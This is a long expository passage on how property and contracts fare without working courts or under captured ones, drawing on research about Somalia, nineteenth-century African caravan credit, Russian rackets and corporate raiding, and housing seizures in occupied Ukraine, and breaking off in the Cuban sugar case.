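Boyce and Bruner ask why people without a working court do not pay for a common guard. In their model, a gun helps its owner keep his own crop and take his neighbour's. Contributing to a common guard also helps him keep his crop, but it reduces what he can take from others, and players left to themselves contribute nothing. A king who taxes them can end the conflict completely, though he may keep the whole surplus. The players can also commit to fund protection before they decide how much to spend on guns. This works only if their resources are productive enough for the size of the population, so it is more likely to work in a camp of fifty miners than in a whole country.

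Evidence from the American West suggests less bloodshed than Hobbes would predict. Edwards and Robinson (2019), in *You gotta fight for your right?*, studied homestead grants, which the government assigned but left settlers to defend. More claims led to more homicides, but the increase was too small to matter economically. However, the government had officially determined who owned what, which may not be true for a family in a collapsed state.

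Where possession decides who owns property, killings are only part of the harm. Owners also have to stay on their property or pay somebody they trust to do so. A miner at Jackass Gulch, for example, could lose his claim by leaving it for five days in the working season. By contrast, an owner whose title courts enforce can live in another city, let the land to a tenant or borrow against it.

Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili reply that a state can make property less secure. Between 1747 and 1880 Afghanistan had a decentralised and at times fragmented government, yet trade routes grew and some private rights to land developed. Abdur Rahman Khan, who ruled from 1880 to 1901, built a much stronger state. He waged war on the customary institutions that might have restrained him, treated the Hazara minority with particular brutality, and banned railways. Trade came to a violent halt, and many people's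 property became less secure. The communists who seized power in 1978 decreed a large-scale redistribution of land, which Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili regard as the trigger for the decades of war that followed. Boyce and Bruner give the older example of William the Conqueror, who declared all the land in England his own and, when he needed money, took back estates he had granted and sold them to higher bidders. Some economists make a similar case by comparing Somalia before and after its government fell.

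The two arguments assume different alternatives to statelessness. Gonzalez cites cross-country studies that link a weaker rule of law to lower investment and growth. These support Hobbes if the alternative is a state whose courts also bind its rulers. Abdur Rahman's state was strong but had no such courts. A village council and a few armed relatives can often protect a farmer from another family, and perhaps from a small gang, but they had little chance against his army.

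## Contracts and protection without courts

A family can hold a house without courts by living in it, but a lender has no similar way to hold money already lent. When courts stop working, the damage to a contract depends mainly on how much one side has to entrust to the other and for how long.

### Which contracts survive

A cash sale needs very little trust, because the buyer can inspect the goods and both sides hand over at the same moment. The World Bank economists Nenova and Harford (2004) found in *Anarchy and Invention* that competition thrived in simple trades such as retail and construction in Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. Even a cash sale is risky for someone who has travelled to make it. Anderson and Young (2000) point out in *Trade Implies Law* that, without the rule of law, the other side can exploit a trader who has already paid the costs of trading. A buyer who knows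 that carrying the goods home is expensive will cut his offer.

A supplier who delivers on Monday and expects payment on Friday takes a larger risk than one who is paid on delivery. If he delivers every month, the deal can still be a self-enforcing contract, which each side keeps because it would lose more by breaking it. Suppose a shop owes 100 for each delivery and makes a profit of 10 on it, and a supplier who isn't paid never comes back. The hazard rate is the chance each month that the dealings will end anyway, perhaps because fighting closes the road. At a hazard rate of 5%, the shop can expect 19 more deliveries, worth 190 in profit, so it pays. At 10% it can expect only nine, worth 90, so it does better to keep the 100. War can therefore end credit between two partners by raising the hazard rate, even if neither has become less honest.

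Long loans are more fragile, because the borrower receives all the money at the start and gains nothing by repaying unless he wants to borrow again. A lease has the same weakness, as the warehouse owner found when her tenant stayed. An insurer collects premiums for years and may disappear when the claims arrive.

*Private sector response to the absence of government institutions in Somalia* (Nenova 2004) draws on 31 interviews with most of the country's major companies. Partnerships tended to be short-lived because disputes went unresolved. Trade credit came from foreign partners and usually ran for a year at most. Lending by money-transfer firms to businesses seemed unviable even with collateral. Nenova attributes this to religion and to investors' wish to be directly involved in what they finance. A lender who could not enforce a loan in court would also have good reason to want direct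 involvement.

### Reputation, collateral and hostages

Reputation protects a deal when a cheat needs the people who would hear about the cheating. Nenova found that Somali businessmen relied on reputation, clan ties and trust, but she expected reputation to work less well as they dealt with people outside their communities. Fitzpatrick similarly argues that shared norms about land can weaken once community members start dealing with outsiders.

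Reputation also fails against someone who can take what he wants by force, unless his victims can avoid him. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) explains that a boycott works when the strong party stays put and the weak can leave, as when merchants avoid a medieval town whose ruler robs them. If the strong party travels and the weak can't move, he can rob them even if they refuse to deal with him.

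A lender who holds the collateral, as a pawnbroker does, doesn't need a court to enforce the loan, but the borrower has to trust the lender. Somali importers who wanted a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a foreign supplier, usually had to deposit the full price with a bank abroad, mostly in Dubai. As much as $1.5 million could be tied up there for 45 days before the goods arrived. The bank took almost no risk, while the importer had to rely on the bank's honesty or on a court with power over it.

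A good hostage avoids this problem because it matters a great deal to the person who gives it and is worth little to the person who holds it. An essential service can serve a similar purpose. In the late 1990s a Somali businessman, Abdirazak Osman, ran the telephone and electricity companies in the northern half of Galkayo, a town divided between hostile clans. He put a telephone substation in the southern half, offered electricity as well, and used the resulting bargaining power to discourage further fighting. A threat to cut off electricity works only until the other side gets its own generator or seizes the supplier's.

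### Trade on credit with raiders

Leeson's main case is a trade in which none of these protections was enough. In the late nineteenth century, villagers in the interior of west central Africa gathered ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came from nearer the coast to collect these goods. The caravans were the villagers' only source of guns, and could rob a village and leave before anyone caught them. Yet by the end of the century, legitimate exports from the interior through Angola alone were worth close to $4 million a year.

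Leeson models the problem as a game. The payoffs below are illustrative, but they follow his ranking, with the village's payoff first.

| | Caravan stays home | Caravan trades | Caravan raids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village keeps a large stock | 5, 4 | 8, 7 | −5, 10 |
| Village keeps only what it needs | 3, 4 | 4, 1 | −3, 2 |

If the village keeps a large stock, the caravan raids it, because raiding gives the caravan 10 and trading gives it only 7. If the village keeps very little, the caravan stays home. The village keeps very little, because that leaves it with 3, while a raid would leave it with −5. Both sides miss a trade that would have given the village 8 and the caravan 7.

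Credit made the trade possible. The caravan handed over cloth, tobacco and alcohol first, and the villagers gathered ivory or rubber afterwards. On its first visit the caravan found almost nothing to steal, so raiding was still worth only 2, while trading was worth 7 at a later date. Staying home was worth 4. If the caravan values a later gain at a share d of an immediate one, it trades when 7d is more than 4, which means d above about 57%, and stays home when d is lower.

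Villagers quickly consumed the goods they received on credit, so the caravan could not take them back. They also dragged out their repayments, which kept their stocks low, and one traveller wrote that the traders waited months and years. The debt gave the caravan a reason to protect the village from other raiders, since villagers who were killed could not repay it.

Traders could still collect debts by force. When one chief could not pay the trader Hassani, Hassani seized ten men and ten goats. In Leeson's model, fear of such a raid is enough to make a village repay, but the model leaves out the work the village saves by not gathering the goods it owes. If that work is hard, the threatened raid would have to do the village more harm to make it repay.

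The method worked poorly where a village's wealth consisted of cattle or enslaved people, because raiders could take them at once. Suppose a raid on such a village is worth 5 instead of 2. Every caravan with d below 71% raids, including those that would otherwise have stayed home. Villages responded by charging tribute to caravans that came to trade. A caravan with d at 90% gains 6.3 from trading and 5 from raiding, so it will pay up to 1.3. If four caravans in five are this patient, a tribute of 0.75 from each covers the 3 lost when the fifth raids. If only half are, each would have to pay 3 and would refuse. Villages often asked for tribute that later raiders would not find or would not want, such as an ox to slaughter at once or a European watch.

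Leeson found few references to credit in the first half of the nineteenth century and many in the second, after the 1836 ban on slave trading in Angola and a shift towards ivory, rubber and wax. This fits his explanation, because credit protects goods that nobody has gathered yet. But he relied mainly on accounts by about twenty European travellers from the later period, so he may have found fewer early references partly because he had fewer early records.

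### Somalia after 1991

Siad Barre, Somalia's dictator since 1969, fell from power in January 1991. War and drought killed about 300,000 people in the following year. The fighting eased in the north-west around 1994 and in the north-east by 1998, but continued sporadically in Mogadishu, the capital. Businesses in most of the country had no working commercial court and usually avoided written agreements.

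Clans took over much of the courts' work. Elders heard disputes, and the clan collected any damages. This cost the parties nothing and took one to two years, which Nenova considers fast by international standards. The minority shareholders of a large livestock company settled their complaint this way while the company kept trading. The system worked worse between clans. In a dispute over the telecoms company Aerolite, a committee of elders from several clans awarded the plaintiff, who came from a weaker clan, an unfairly small sum. Nobody enforced the award, and he received nothing.

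The money-transfer firms, known as hawala, combined several substitutes. Someone in New York who wanted to send money to his family gave an agent the cash and a 5% commission. The agent deposited the cash for transfer to the firm's account in Djibouti or Dubai and sent the details to a clearing house in the Somali city of Hargeisa, which told an agent near the family to pay. Because identity papers were easy to forge, the paying agent asked the recipient questions about his clan and relatives. The money usually arrived within 24 hours. The firms moved between $500 million and $1 billion into Somalia each year.

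The sender had no court to turn to, and neither did the firm if an agent ran off with the cash. The firm therefore took a deposit of at least $10,000 from each agent, limited how much cash he could hold, and gave him a share of the profits. These measures, together with pressure from the agent's clan, kept defaults very rare. Agents also signed a contract, but mostly for reference.

Somalia's telephone companies sold simple services well but struggled to deal with one another. The country had 17,000 telephone lines before 1991. By 2004 it had 112,000 fixed lines and 50,000 mobile subscribers, and the price of an international call had fallen from $5 to $7 a minute to about 50 cents in the large cities. But anyone who wanted to reach every telephone in Hargeisa needed subscriptions with four companies. Linking the networks would have left the companies owing each other money, and Nenova cites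 the difficulty of settling these payments as one reason they avoided it. Companies in Mogadishu eventually agreed on common standards through a Dubai-based association supported by the United Nations. Electricity suppliers charged most households for each light bulb, about 35 cents a day in Hargeisa, to avoid metering them.

Much of the enforcement came from abroad. Some companies registered offshore to use foreign company law, and airlines had their planes checked at foreign airports. This left Somali firms exposed to decisions by foreign governments. According to MERIP's *Financing Terrorism or Survival* (2002), when the United States shut down al-Barakaat, a money-transfer group it accused of financing terrorism, a joint venture of AT&T and British Telecom cut off international service to the group's subsidiary, Somalia's main telecoms provider. Nenova counts the group's closure among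 the causes of a sharp fall in the local currency.

### Was Somalia better off?

In *Better off stateless*, Leeson (2007) compared 18 measures of welfare in Somalia from 1985–1990 with figures from around 2000–2005. Fourteen improved. Life expectancy rose from 46 to 48.5 years, and the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 60% to 43%. Adult literacy and school enrolment fell, and access to water stayed the same. Income per head fell from $836 to $600, but Leeson counts this change as unclear because he thinks foreign aid, military production and false reporting by state firms inflated the earlier figure.

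His evidence on cattle bears more directly on contracts. Brokers in the trade with Kenya guarantee that an animal is not stolen and are liable if it is. Annual sales at Garissa, the main Kenyan border market, rose from under 25,000 cattle in 1989 to over 100,000 in 1998, while brokers' fees stayed the same between 1988 and 1998. Leeson infers from the steady fees that theft had not increased. More competition among brokers could also have held fees down, but sales would probably not have grown so much if trust had broken down.

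The welfare figures are less reliable. Leeson's table shows the share of babies with low birth weight falling from 16% to 0.3%, which is barely credible because it is far below the rate in the richest countries. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, in *Somalia after state collapse*, also found that Somalia's economy improved relative to those of other African countries while the country had no state, but they urge extreme caution about all Somali data. Leeson's comparison also leaves out the worst of the war in 1991 and 1992, as he acknowledges.

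Even if the gains were real, the collapse may not have caused them. Papers collected in Maimbo's *Remittances and Economic Development in Somalia* put money from relatives abroad at 40% of urban household income. Leeson replies that this flow grew partly because of the collapse, since Barre's government had outlawed an earlier transfer system. In a passage that appears in *State Collapse, Informal Networks, and the Dilemma of State Building in Somalia*, the economist Jamil Mubarak argued that most of the economy's resilient features had emerged in response to Barre's policies. If so, Somalis had learned to manage without courts while Barre was still in power, and a country whose courts had worked well might adapt much more slowly.

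Firms that can do without a state may come to prefer a weak one. Clingendael's *Business without borders* describes Somali companies that built their own markets and support governing bodies to the extent that this protects their control of those markets. Iazzolino and Stremlau report in *War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money Across the Somali Territories* that mobile money, for instance, spread for a decade without state regulation before the central bank issued its first licence in February 2021. Leeson claims only that statelessness was better than Barre's government, not that it is better than a government with limited powers.

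### Protection for sale in Russia

Russia in the 1990s still had courts and police, but when Frye and Zhuravskaya (2000) surveyed shopkeepers in three cities for *Rackets, Regulation, and the Rule of Law*, they found frequent contact with protection rackets. Heavier regulation was associated with weaker legal institutions and a higher chance of contact with a racket. They argue that oppressive rules push businesses into the unofficial economy, where they have to hire protection. A shop that hides its income can hardly show its books to a judge. The survey can't rule out that corrupt officials both wrote the rules and worked with the rackets. Frye and Zhuravskaya also report that shopkeepers saw the rackets mainly as a substitute for the police.

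*Violent Entrepreneurs* (2002), by the sociologist Vadim Volkov, describes the services that Russian businesses bought from their protectors, known as "roofs". A roof might look into a new partner's background, collect debts, and settle a dispute by meeting the other side's roof. A 1992 law allowed private security companies, and many former police and KGB officers went to work in them. When two roofs settled a dispute, the stronger one had an advantage whatever the terms of the contract, much as the stronger clan did in the Aerolite case.

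Russian firms later went back to the courts. In *Threats to Property Rights in Russia*, Gans-Morse found from interviews and a survey that firms made extensive use of courts, and increasingly of lawyers and private arbitration, instead of rackets and private security agencies. He does not think the rule of law had arrived, because new threats to property had emerged and a court that collects debts can also help someone seize a company. He attributes much of the change to the firms themselves. A firm that expects its rivals to use force or bribes sees little point in suing, but as more firms sue, each has more reason to do so. Expectations kept the officers at work in much the same way in the example of the hundred policemen.

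### The protector's own interest

Anyone strong enough to make a debtor pay is strong enough to keep the money. Suppose a protector charges a merchant 1,000 a month and recovers a debt of 30,000 for him, and the merchant will stop paying if the protector keeps it. If the protector has a 2% chance each month of losing the district to a rival, he can expect 50 months of fees, worth 50,000, and does better to hand over the money. At 5% he can expect only 20,000 and does better to keep the money, even though the merchant's right to it is the same.

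Bargaining the fee down can make the merchant less safe. With a fee of 500 a month and a monthly hazard rate of 2%, the future fees are worth 25,000, so the protector does better by keeping the 30,000. A higher fee gives him a reason to leave the merchant in business, provided it doesn't drive the merchant away.

The economist Mancur Olson made the same argument about rulers. A strongman who expects to stay and takes a share of everything people produce earns more by letting them produce than by looting them once. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) extends this reasoning, and Leeson's model of credit, to a superintelligent AI. In Somalia, according to a 2005 *Economist* report that Leeson quotes, local strongmen seldom took more than 5% in taxes, and security cost about another 5%, or more in Mogadishu. These low rates fit Olson's argument, but the strongmen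 may also have feared that traders would switch ports or that an angry clan would retaliate.

A protector with a good record can still try to gain more power, as an Islamic court in north Mogadishu did. The court recruited judges and a militia, and for several years enforced the law with what Nenova calls exemplary commitment and incorruptibility. Then its leader tried to take over the port of El Ma'an, set up a system of taxes and move into politics. The warlords and clan leaders, who had their own revenues to defend, stripped the court of its power.

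## When courts and registers serve the taker

Warlords stopped the Islamic court in Mogadishu, but an army that controls a whole city has few such rivals. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, and it has since opened its own courts and register offices there. They work well enough to handle thousands of property cases.

Capture can leave an owner worse off than the collapse in Kabul did. A cousin living in the flat may be enough to keep it after a collapse, but may make no difference when the courts are captured. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2026) describes a case from October 2025 in Mariupol, the port city that Russian forces besieged and took in 2022. The owner of a flat was too ill to travel but was seeking the permission she needed to register it. She had no utility debts, and a relative lived there. The judge had evidence of all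 this but still transferred the flat to the occupation authorities.

### How an owned flat becomes ownerless

Article 225 of Russia's Civil Code treats property as ownerless if it has no owner, its owner is unknown, or its owner has given it up. The annexation laws of October 2022 let the occupation authorities apply this idea to private homes. Regional rules then listed the signs of an ownerless home: more than a year of unpaid utility bills, disuse that endangers the building, or no entry in Russia's property register, which is the case for every family with only Ukrainian papers.

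According to Комсомольская правда's *Недвижимость в ДНР*, a Russian newspaper article, the register office in Donetsk said in 2026 that rights under earlier documents stay valid without a register entry, and that registration only confirms them. But Human Rights Watch reviewed more than 300 judgments and found that most courts treated the missing entry as sufficient grounds for a transfer.

The original deadline for re-registering was January 2028. In late 2025 the authorities moved it to July 2026, arguing that people had already had "more than enough time". The Russian parliament later extended it to 1 January 2027. The Ukrainian journalist Толстокорова explains in *Уберегти житло від «націоналізації» РФ. Які шанси ще є у переселенців?* that after that date an owner will first have to get her Ukrainian papers confirmed by a special commission or a Russian court. The original deadline did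 not protect people who relied on it. In October 2025 a homeowner in Donetsk region wrote to the court that she could not travel but meant to register before 2028. The judge ruled that only her appearance in person could stop the transfer, and gave her house to the municipality.

Most absent owners cannot meet the requirement to appear in person. They have to bring the original documents to a service centre, where officials routinely refuse Ukrainian passports although the law does not explicitly require a Russian one. Both a representative and the person who grants the power of attorney must hold Russian passports. Ukrainian citizens can reach the occupied areas only through Russia, usually via Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, where the FSB, Russia's security service, questions them and searches their phones.

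Estimates differ on how many owners are let in. The Ukrainian group East SOS estimates one in four. Толстокорова cites another Ukrainian group that put refusals at 70–80% in 2024, and the FSB, which put them at 25% in 2025. The round trip costs about 1,000 euros. If a flat is worth 20,000 euros to its owner, a one-in-four chance of entry is worth 5,000 euros and a three-in-four chance is worth 15,000, so on money alone the trip makes sense at either rate. But a single contact in a phone can be enough for a refusal, which often comes with a ban of up to 50 years, and registering the property usually means taking Russian citizenship. In 2024 a 74-year-old woman travelled from Germany to register her flat in Mariupol. When officials turned down her Ukrainian passport, she took a Russian one solely to keep her home.

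Resident owners who accept the court's authority and can satisfy the officials sometimes win. A family from Berdiansk jointly owned a flat where the grandmother lived, while the two other owners were in Kyiv. One of those two tried to travel and received a 50-year ban. The family went to a Russian court, which accepted that the Kyiv owners could not come and allowed the flat to be re-registered.

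If nobody re-registers a home, anyone may report it as ownerless. The local authority then has ten days to post a notice online and at the building's entrance, and the owner has 30 days to appear. A commission inspects the home and checks with the register and the utility companies. If the owner does not appear, another official body declares the home ownerless and takes over its management. Three months later the authority can ask a court for ownership. In one case from Yenakiieve, the notice went up on 31 May 2024, the declaration followed on 7 February 2025, the court ruled on 5 August, and the transfer took effect on 8 September, just over fifteen months after the notice.

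The authorities often know who the owner is. One notice in Mariupol described a flat as ownerless property "whose owners have left Mariupol". In a village near the city, a judge took a house even though officials had identified its owner from archive records. Officials can also use records to decide where to look. In August 2025 the Russian authorities reported that they had registered 4.6 million properties in the four regions and found 550,000 more, roughly one in ten of the total, with no documentation. This gives them a list of properties to inspect.

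Until the end of 2025, a judge had to approve the transfer of a home declared ownerless to the municipality. According to Інше ТВ's *В окупованому Маріуполі формують список "безхазяйного" житла* (2026), the occupation authorities in Donetsk region passed a law that December under which a home becomes municipal as soon as they enter it in the register of ownerless property. A federal law of the same month lists who may receive such homes, including local officials, teachers, health workers and Russian passport holders who lost housing in the war. The list also includes people whose own homes the authorities have seized as ownerless, so a family that lost its flat this way could receive one taken from someone else.

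The last step is resale. JAMnews' *Russia passes law to seize apartments of residents in occupied Ukrainian territories* reports that the federal law lets a state body, the Territorial Development Fund, rent out and sell the homes. Sokolova (2026), in *Russians snap up new homes built on Ukraine 'graveyard'*, describes flats that developers have built for sale on the sites of destroyed buildings. In Mariupol, for example, the occupiers demolished the historic Clock House, put up a building with a different layout, and sold the flats mostly to Russians, according to NV's *Оккупанты передали часть квартир в Мариуполе в федеральную собственность РФ*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Former residents who wanted to stay had to pay a deposit three times the compensation they had been offered. The flats described in the former owners' deeds no longer exist.

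Officials give a practical reason for the seizures. Irina Prokopenko, who runs the municipal property department in Donetsk, told Шафирко (2026), in *В ДНР напомнили о сроках по упрощенной перерегистрации жилья*, that in half-empty blocks heating bills go unpaid and burst pipes go unnoticed. These problems are real, but a temporary tenant or a charge against the flat would deal with them. They also do not explain why judges took occupied homes whose bills were paid.

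### Counting the homes

Published figures differ widely because they cover different stages of the procedure. The UN's human rights mission reported in November 2026 that over 56,400 homes were on the lists and that the authorities had taken at least 6,500. 24 Канал's *Россияне массово отбирают жилье украинцев* gives the breakdown for Mariupol. Главком's *Росіяни заявили про передачу квартир маріупольців військовим РФ* adds a count by Radio Liberty journalists and the Russian administration's claim about homes it has given out.

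| Homes | Area | Date | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as possibly ownerless | All occupied regions | October 2026 | over 56,400 | 24 Канал |
| Taken by court order | All occupied regions | October 2026 | at least 6,500 | 24 Канал |
| Taken by court order | Mariupol | October 2026 | over 2,200 | 24 Канал |
| Listed as possibly ownerless | Mariupol | March 2026 | 12,948 | Інше ТВ |
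| Entered in the ownerless register | Mariupol | April 2026 | about 4,030 | Інше ТВ |
| Declared ownerless since 2023 | Mariupol | June 2026 | at least 25,000 | Главком |
| Given to new residents | Mariupol | September 2026 | over 3,600 | Главком |

The Radio Liberty figure probably includes homes at every stage over three years, some of which may have come off the lists again. The UN's figure of 6,500 covers only transfers by a court. Since January 2026 the authorities have been able to take a home without going to court, so the UN's figure will leave out more homes as time passes. The UN counted about 38,000 homes on the lists in November 2025, so the authorities added around 1,700 a month over the next eleven months.

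### Syria's Law No. 10

Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria, issued a law in April 2018 that used similar steps. It extended a 2012 decree on two redevelopment zones in Damascus to the whole country, according to Syrians for Truth and Justice's *Syria Law No. 10 of 2018* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2018) describes the procedure. The president could declare a redevelopment zone by decree without meeting any stated criteria. Within a week, the local authority had to ask the land office for a list of owners, which the office had 45 days to supply. Anyone missing from the list then had 30 days to prove ownership. If they failed, the town took the property and paid nothing.

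After widespread condemnation, the Syrian government extended the deadline for claiming property from 30 days to a year in November 2018, according to TIMEP, a Washington policy institute. Other obstacles remained. The Nuhanovic Foundation points to missing local registers and documents, a compulsory security clearance and the lack of any appeal. A refugee who had fled Assad's security services would have needed their approval to keep a house. Amnesty International's *Syria* adds that people in informal settlements mostly had no entry in the register, and that many widows' deeds were in their husbands' names.

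Owners on the list did not have to file a claim, but they still lost their houses. The law gave them minority stakes in a new public-private company instead, in proportion to an official valuation that they could hardly challenge. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) expected those valuations to fall well below market value because of the war.

Syria's law gave the least to people who possessed property but had never held title to it. In Mariupol, even a family with clear title under Ukrainian law has to start again. Criticisms of the Syrian law mostly concern what it allowed and don't count the homes it took, so this comparison is more about procedures than results.

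### Stealing a company with its own seal

Some people who stayed in Mariupol have also lost homes. Residents of two buildings there told the Russian parliament that the events of the past three years were "a raider seizure of our property", according to Euromaidan Press. Russians had for years used the word for corporate raids, or *reiderstvo*, in which a gang takes a firm from its owners with forged or corruptly obtained papers.

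*Corporate Raiding and the Role of the State in Russia* (Rochlitz, 2013) opens with a typical story. An entrepreneur arrives at his office one morning to find armed men there. A lawyer shows him a forged document with a local judge's official seal, which declares that he no longer owns the firm. He calls the police. An officer reads the document, says it is legal and asks him to leave. After long proceedings a court agrees that the document was forged, but by then the raiders have sold the assets and disappeared.

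Raiders spend longer preparing a raid than carrying it out. They buy up the target company's debts, falsify its internal documents to gain control, file civil suits against it, and pay for criminal cases against it, according to a 2008 article by Thomas Firestone, a legal adviser at the US embassy in Moscow, summarised in The Moscow Times' *The State Raided Me*. *Armed Injustice*, a law journal article, lists the documents raiders use to justify the seizure: shareholders' resolutions, court judgments and state registration papers.

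A company is easier to steal in this way than a warehouse, because a register entry and a few papers establish who controls it. Bill Browder's fund Hermitage lost several companies. In a page from his book reproduced by The Komisar Scoop (2019), a colleague explains that anyone with a company's original seals, ownership certificates and registration files can change its owners without their knowledge. Browder's side found the theft by checking the ownership database. Police had earlier taken the seals and founding documents in searches, according to a press report reproduced on the blog Starting Points, and Hermitage's tax adviser, Sergei Magnitsky, concluded that the thieves must have used them. These accounts come from the victims, who suspected a police officer of involvement.

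Bribes for seizing a firm were cheap. The Moscow Times' *Bribe to Illegally Seize a Firm Put at $30,000* gives minimum prices from a report on raiding: about $5,000 for copies of a company's real estate documents, $10,000 to replace the founders or chief executive in its charter, and $10,000 to delay court proceedings. These total $25,000. A raider who can quickly sell a firm's building for $1 million breaks even on these bribes if one raid in forty succeeds. The real estate documents show him which firms own a building worth seizing.

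Raids could also fail. NBC News' *In Russia, corporate thugs use legal guise* describes a raid on a Moscow company called Na Ilyinke, in which somebody used a forged power of attorney to move shares to new owners. The shareholders learned of it from a letter and quickly secured an investigation by the financial regulator, which suspended the transactions and revoked the licence of the depository, the firm that kept the share records. The raiders had got past the depository but had no influence over the regulator. Where capture is partial, an owner who finds out in time can sometimes get help from an official who has not been corrupted.

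Nobody knows how many raids there were. Rochlitz searched about 1,500 newspaper articles and counted 312 raids between 1999 and 2010, or 26 a year, including only cases that two independent sources confirmed. A veteran police official put the figure as high as 10,000 a year, with fewer than 100 leading to convictions. Baltic Worlds' *Attention, Muscovites! A pretend remodeling is in progress* repeats an estimate of 60,000. Rochlitz's number is best read as a minimum, and the larger ones are guesses. One reason for the gap, according to RUSI's *Corporate Raiding in Russia*, is that the agencies responsible for investigating raids frequently take part in them.

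Rochlitz also found that state agencies became more involved in raids from 2003. Raids were more common in regions with better election results for the president and his party, and rarer where the governor had strong local ties. He suggests that Moscow may tolerate some theft by regional officials who deliver votes. The finding about governors fits Olson's argument about strongmen who expect to stay. Both regional patterns are correlations in newspaper data, though Rochlitz controlled for differences in press freedom between regions.

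### Foreign companies under temporary management

On 25 April 2023 Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 302, which allows the state to take over the management of assets owned by investors from "unfriendly" countries. An administrator, by default the federal property agency, exercises all the owner's powers except the power to sell, and the seized business pays the administrator's costs. In about two thirds of the takeovers the administrator was someone other than the agency, often a Russian group in the same line of business, according to *Russia's President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Morgan Lewis.

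In April 2023, a decree put the Russian power companies of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper, its first two targets, under temporary state management. Managers from the state oil company Rosneft became the companies' directors the next day, the Warsaw institute OSW (2023) reported. Fortum kept its shares under the decree but lost control of the company. In August 2025, Putin put another Fortum business, a firm that repairs power plant equipment, under the state property agency's temporary management. Fortum was still its only shareholder at the end of 2024, according to Interfax's *Russian energy service asset of Fortum transfers to temporary management* (2025). In both cases, Fortum's registered ownership did not prevent the state from taking control.

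In July 2023 Russia took over the local businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg. Fortune (2023) reported that the state property agency put Taimuraz Bolloyev in charge of Carlsberg's Baltika breweries. Carlsberg already had a buyer and was waiting for the government's permission to sell, according to The Bell's *Putin allows the nationalization of Russia’s largest Western-owned consumer companies*.

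The Moscow Times (2023) reported that foreign companies with permission to sell had to accept a 50% discount and pay an exit fee of at least 10% of the price, so the owner of a business worth 100 received at most 45. An owner who expects to keep the full 100 without a takeover and get nothing after one is better off selling for 45 if it puts the chance of a takeover above 55%. A few well-publicised seizures could therefore lead many owners to sell to Russian buyers without further decrees.

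By January 2026, 547 foreign companies had left Russia completely, according to the Kyiv School of Economics' *79th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies*. Of the 21 exits in the last quarter of 2025, eleven were sales, nine were liquidations and one was a seizure. Some of these firms would have left anyway because of sanctions or pressure at home, so the figures don't show how many sold because they feared seizure.

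On 24 August 2026 Putin extended the method to Russian owners. Decree No. 604 allows a takeover of any business that fails to secure critical infrastructure, and it explicitly counts ineffective protection against drones as a failure. Morgan Lewis considers the conditions deliberately vague and thinks even businesses that comply could be at risk.

### Why takers want papers

A person can live in someone else's flat with only a key, but needs a title to sell it to a stranger or borrow against it, for the reason Hodgson gave about secured lending. The Russian authorities' new register held about 7 million properties by July 2026. They describe it as the legal basis for sales, mortgages and inheritance, according to Вільне Радіо's *Росіяни нібито створять реєстр нерухомості на ТОТ України до кінця 2026-го*. They also offer low-interest mortgages to Russians who move to Mariupol.

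Legal documents also reduce the number of people needed to seize property. In December 2025 the authorities in Mariupol declared one woman's flat ownerless along with 341 other properties. Taking all 342 by force would have required a squad at each one, whereas officials, like the English bailiff, will act on a document. The police officer in Rochlitz's story only had to believe that a seal was genuine, and did not need to know about the plot.

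The best evidence that legal title still has value comes from people who could already take property by force. In the 1990s, masked men with automatic rifles stormed the headquarters of Russian companies and made the owners sign transfer documents, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Once the raiders held a company, the signatures could only have helped them deal with someone else, such as a registrar, a buyer or a later judge. TraCCC, a research centre on corruption at George Mason University, lists "legalization" as the last of the four stages of a raid.

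Title papers from courts and registers that serve the taker are worth much less abroad. Ukraine treats property transfers in the Russian-occupied regions as void, and most other countries do not recognise them. Foreign judges have had to decide what Russian papers were worth in disputes such as those over the oil company Yukos. A Russian buyer in Mariupol may not care if he expects Russia to keep the city.

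Sometimes a legal declaration plays no visible part in a seizure. A Ukrainian couple owned a hotel near the Sea of Azov and left a manager in charge. In March 2025 people from another town moved in, reportedly with the approval of the local occupation chief. The regional administration did not declare the hotel ownerless until May, in a notice published online but not posted at the hotel. By September men whom the owners linked to the authorities had forced the manager out without showing him any document. The declaration may still help someone sell the hotel later.

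The authorities dropped the court hearing but kept the register. The hearing had rarely changed the result, because Human Rights Watch found only a few cases in which a court stopped a transfer. By early 2026 the courts had published judgments in only 2,113 of 8,116 cases. If the authorities had mainly wanted to look lawful to outsiders, they would have had more reason to keep the judges. They may also have wanted to speed up the process, because a backlog of thousands of cases delays moving new residents into the flats.

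Vadim Pikuz, acting head of Mariupol's district council on the Ukrainian side, told Новини.LIVE for *Оккупанты признали "бесхозными" 4 тыс. квартир в Мариуполе* that some people offered flats with new deeds turn them down because they know the flats belong to somebody else. Others accept, and he said about 2,000 flats had already been handed over.

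## Titles that foreign courts still recognise

A title that nobody will enforce locally may still be worth something if the possessor needs outsiders to buy, insure, finance or admit the property, and those outsiders recognise the old title. If an airline keeps someone else's Boeing and flies it to Paris, the owner can ask a French court to hold the plane at the airport. The new occupant of a flat in Mariupol, however, may never need a foreign judge to accept his deed.

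The title's value then depends mostly on what the possessor needs from abroad. Suppose a plane has eight years of flying left and the owner has no way to get it back. The airline that kept it earns $3 million a year flying it on domestic routes, or $5 million if it can also fly it abroad. Ignoring interest, the airline would gain $16 million by buying the title, so the two sides might agree on any price below that. If the airline only wants the plane for domestic flights, it has no reason to pay anything, even if the plane cost $100 million.

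### The sugar in the Cuban port

Foreign courts sometimes rule against the earlier owner. They usually decide who owns movable property by the law of the place where it was when it changed hands, and a revolutionary government can write that law.

In 1960 Cuba expropriated CAV, a sugar company with mostly American shareholders. Farr Whitlock, a New York commodity broker, had already agreed to buy a cargo of CAV's sugar, which was on a ship in a Cuban port. *Throwback Thursday*, on Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that the broker had to sign a second contract with the Cuban government to get the sugar released. Farr Whitlock resold the sugar for about $175,000, which it owed to either Cuba or CAV, depending on whether the expropriation was valid. The money went to a court-appointed receiver, Peter Sabbatino, and a Cuban state bank sued him for it.

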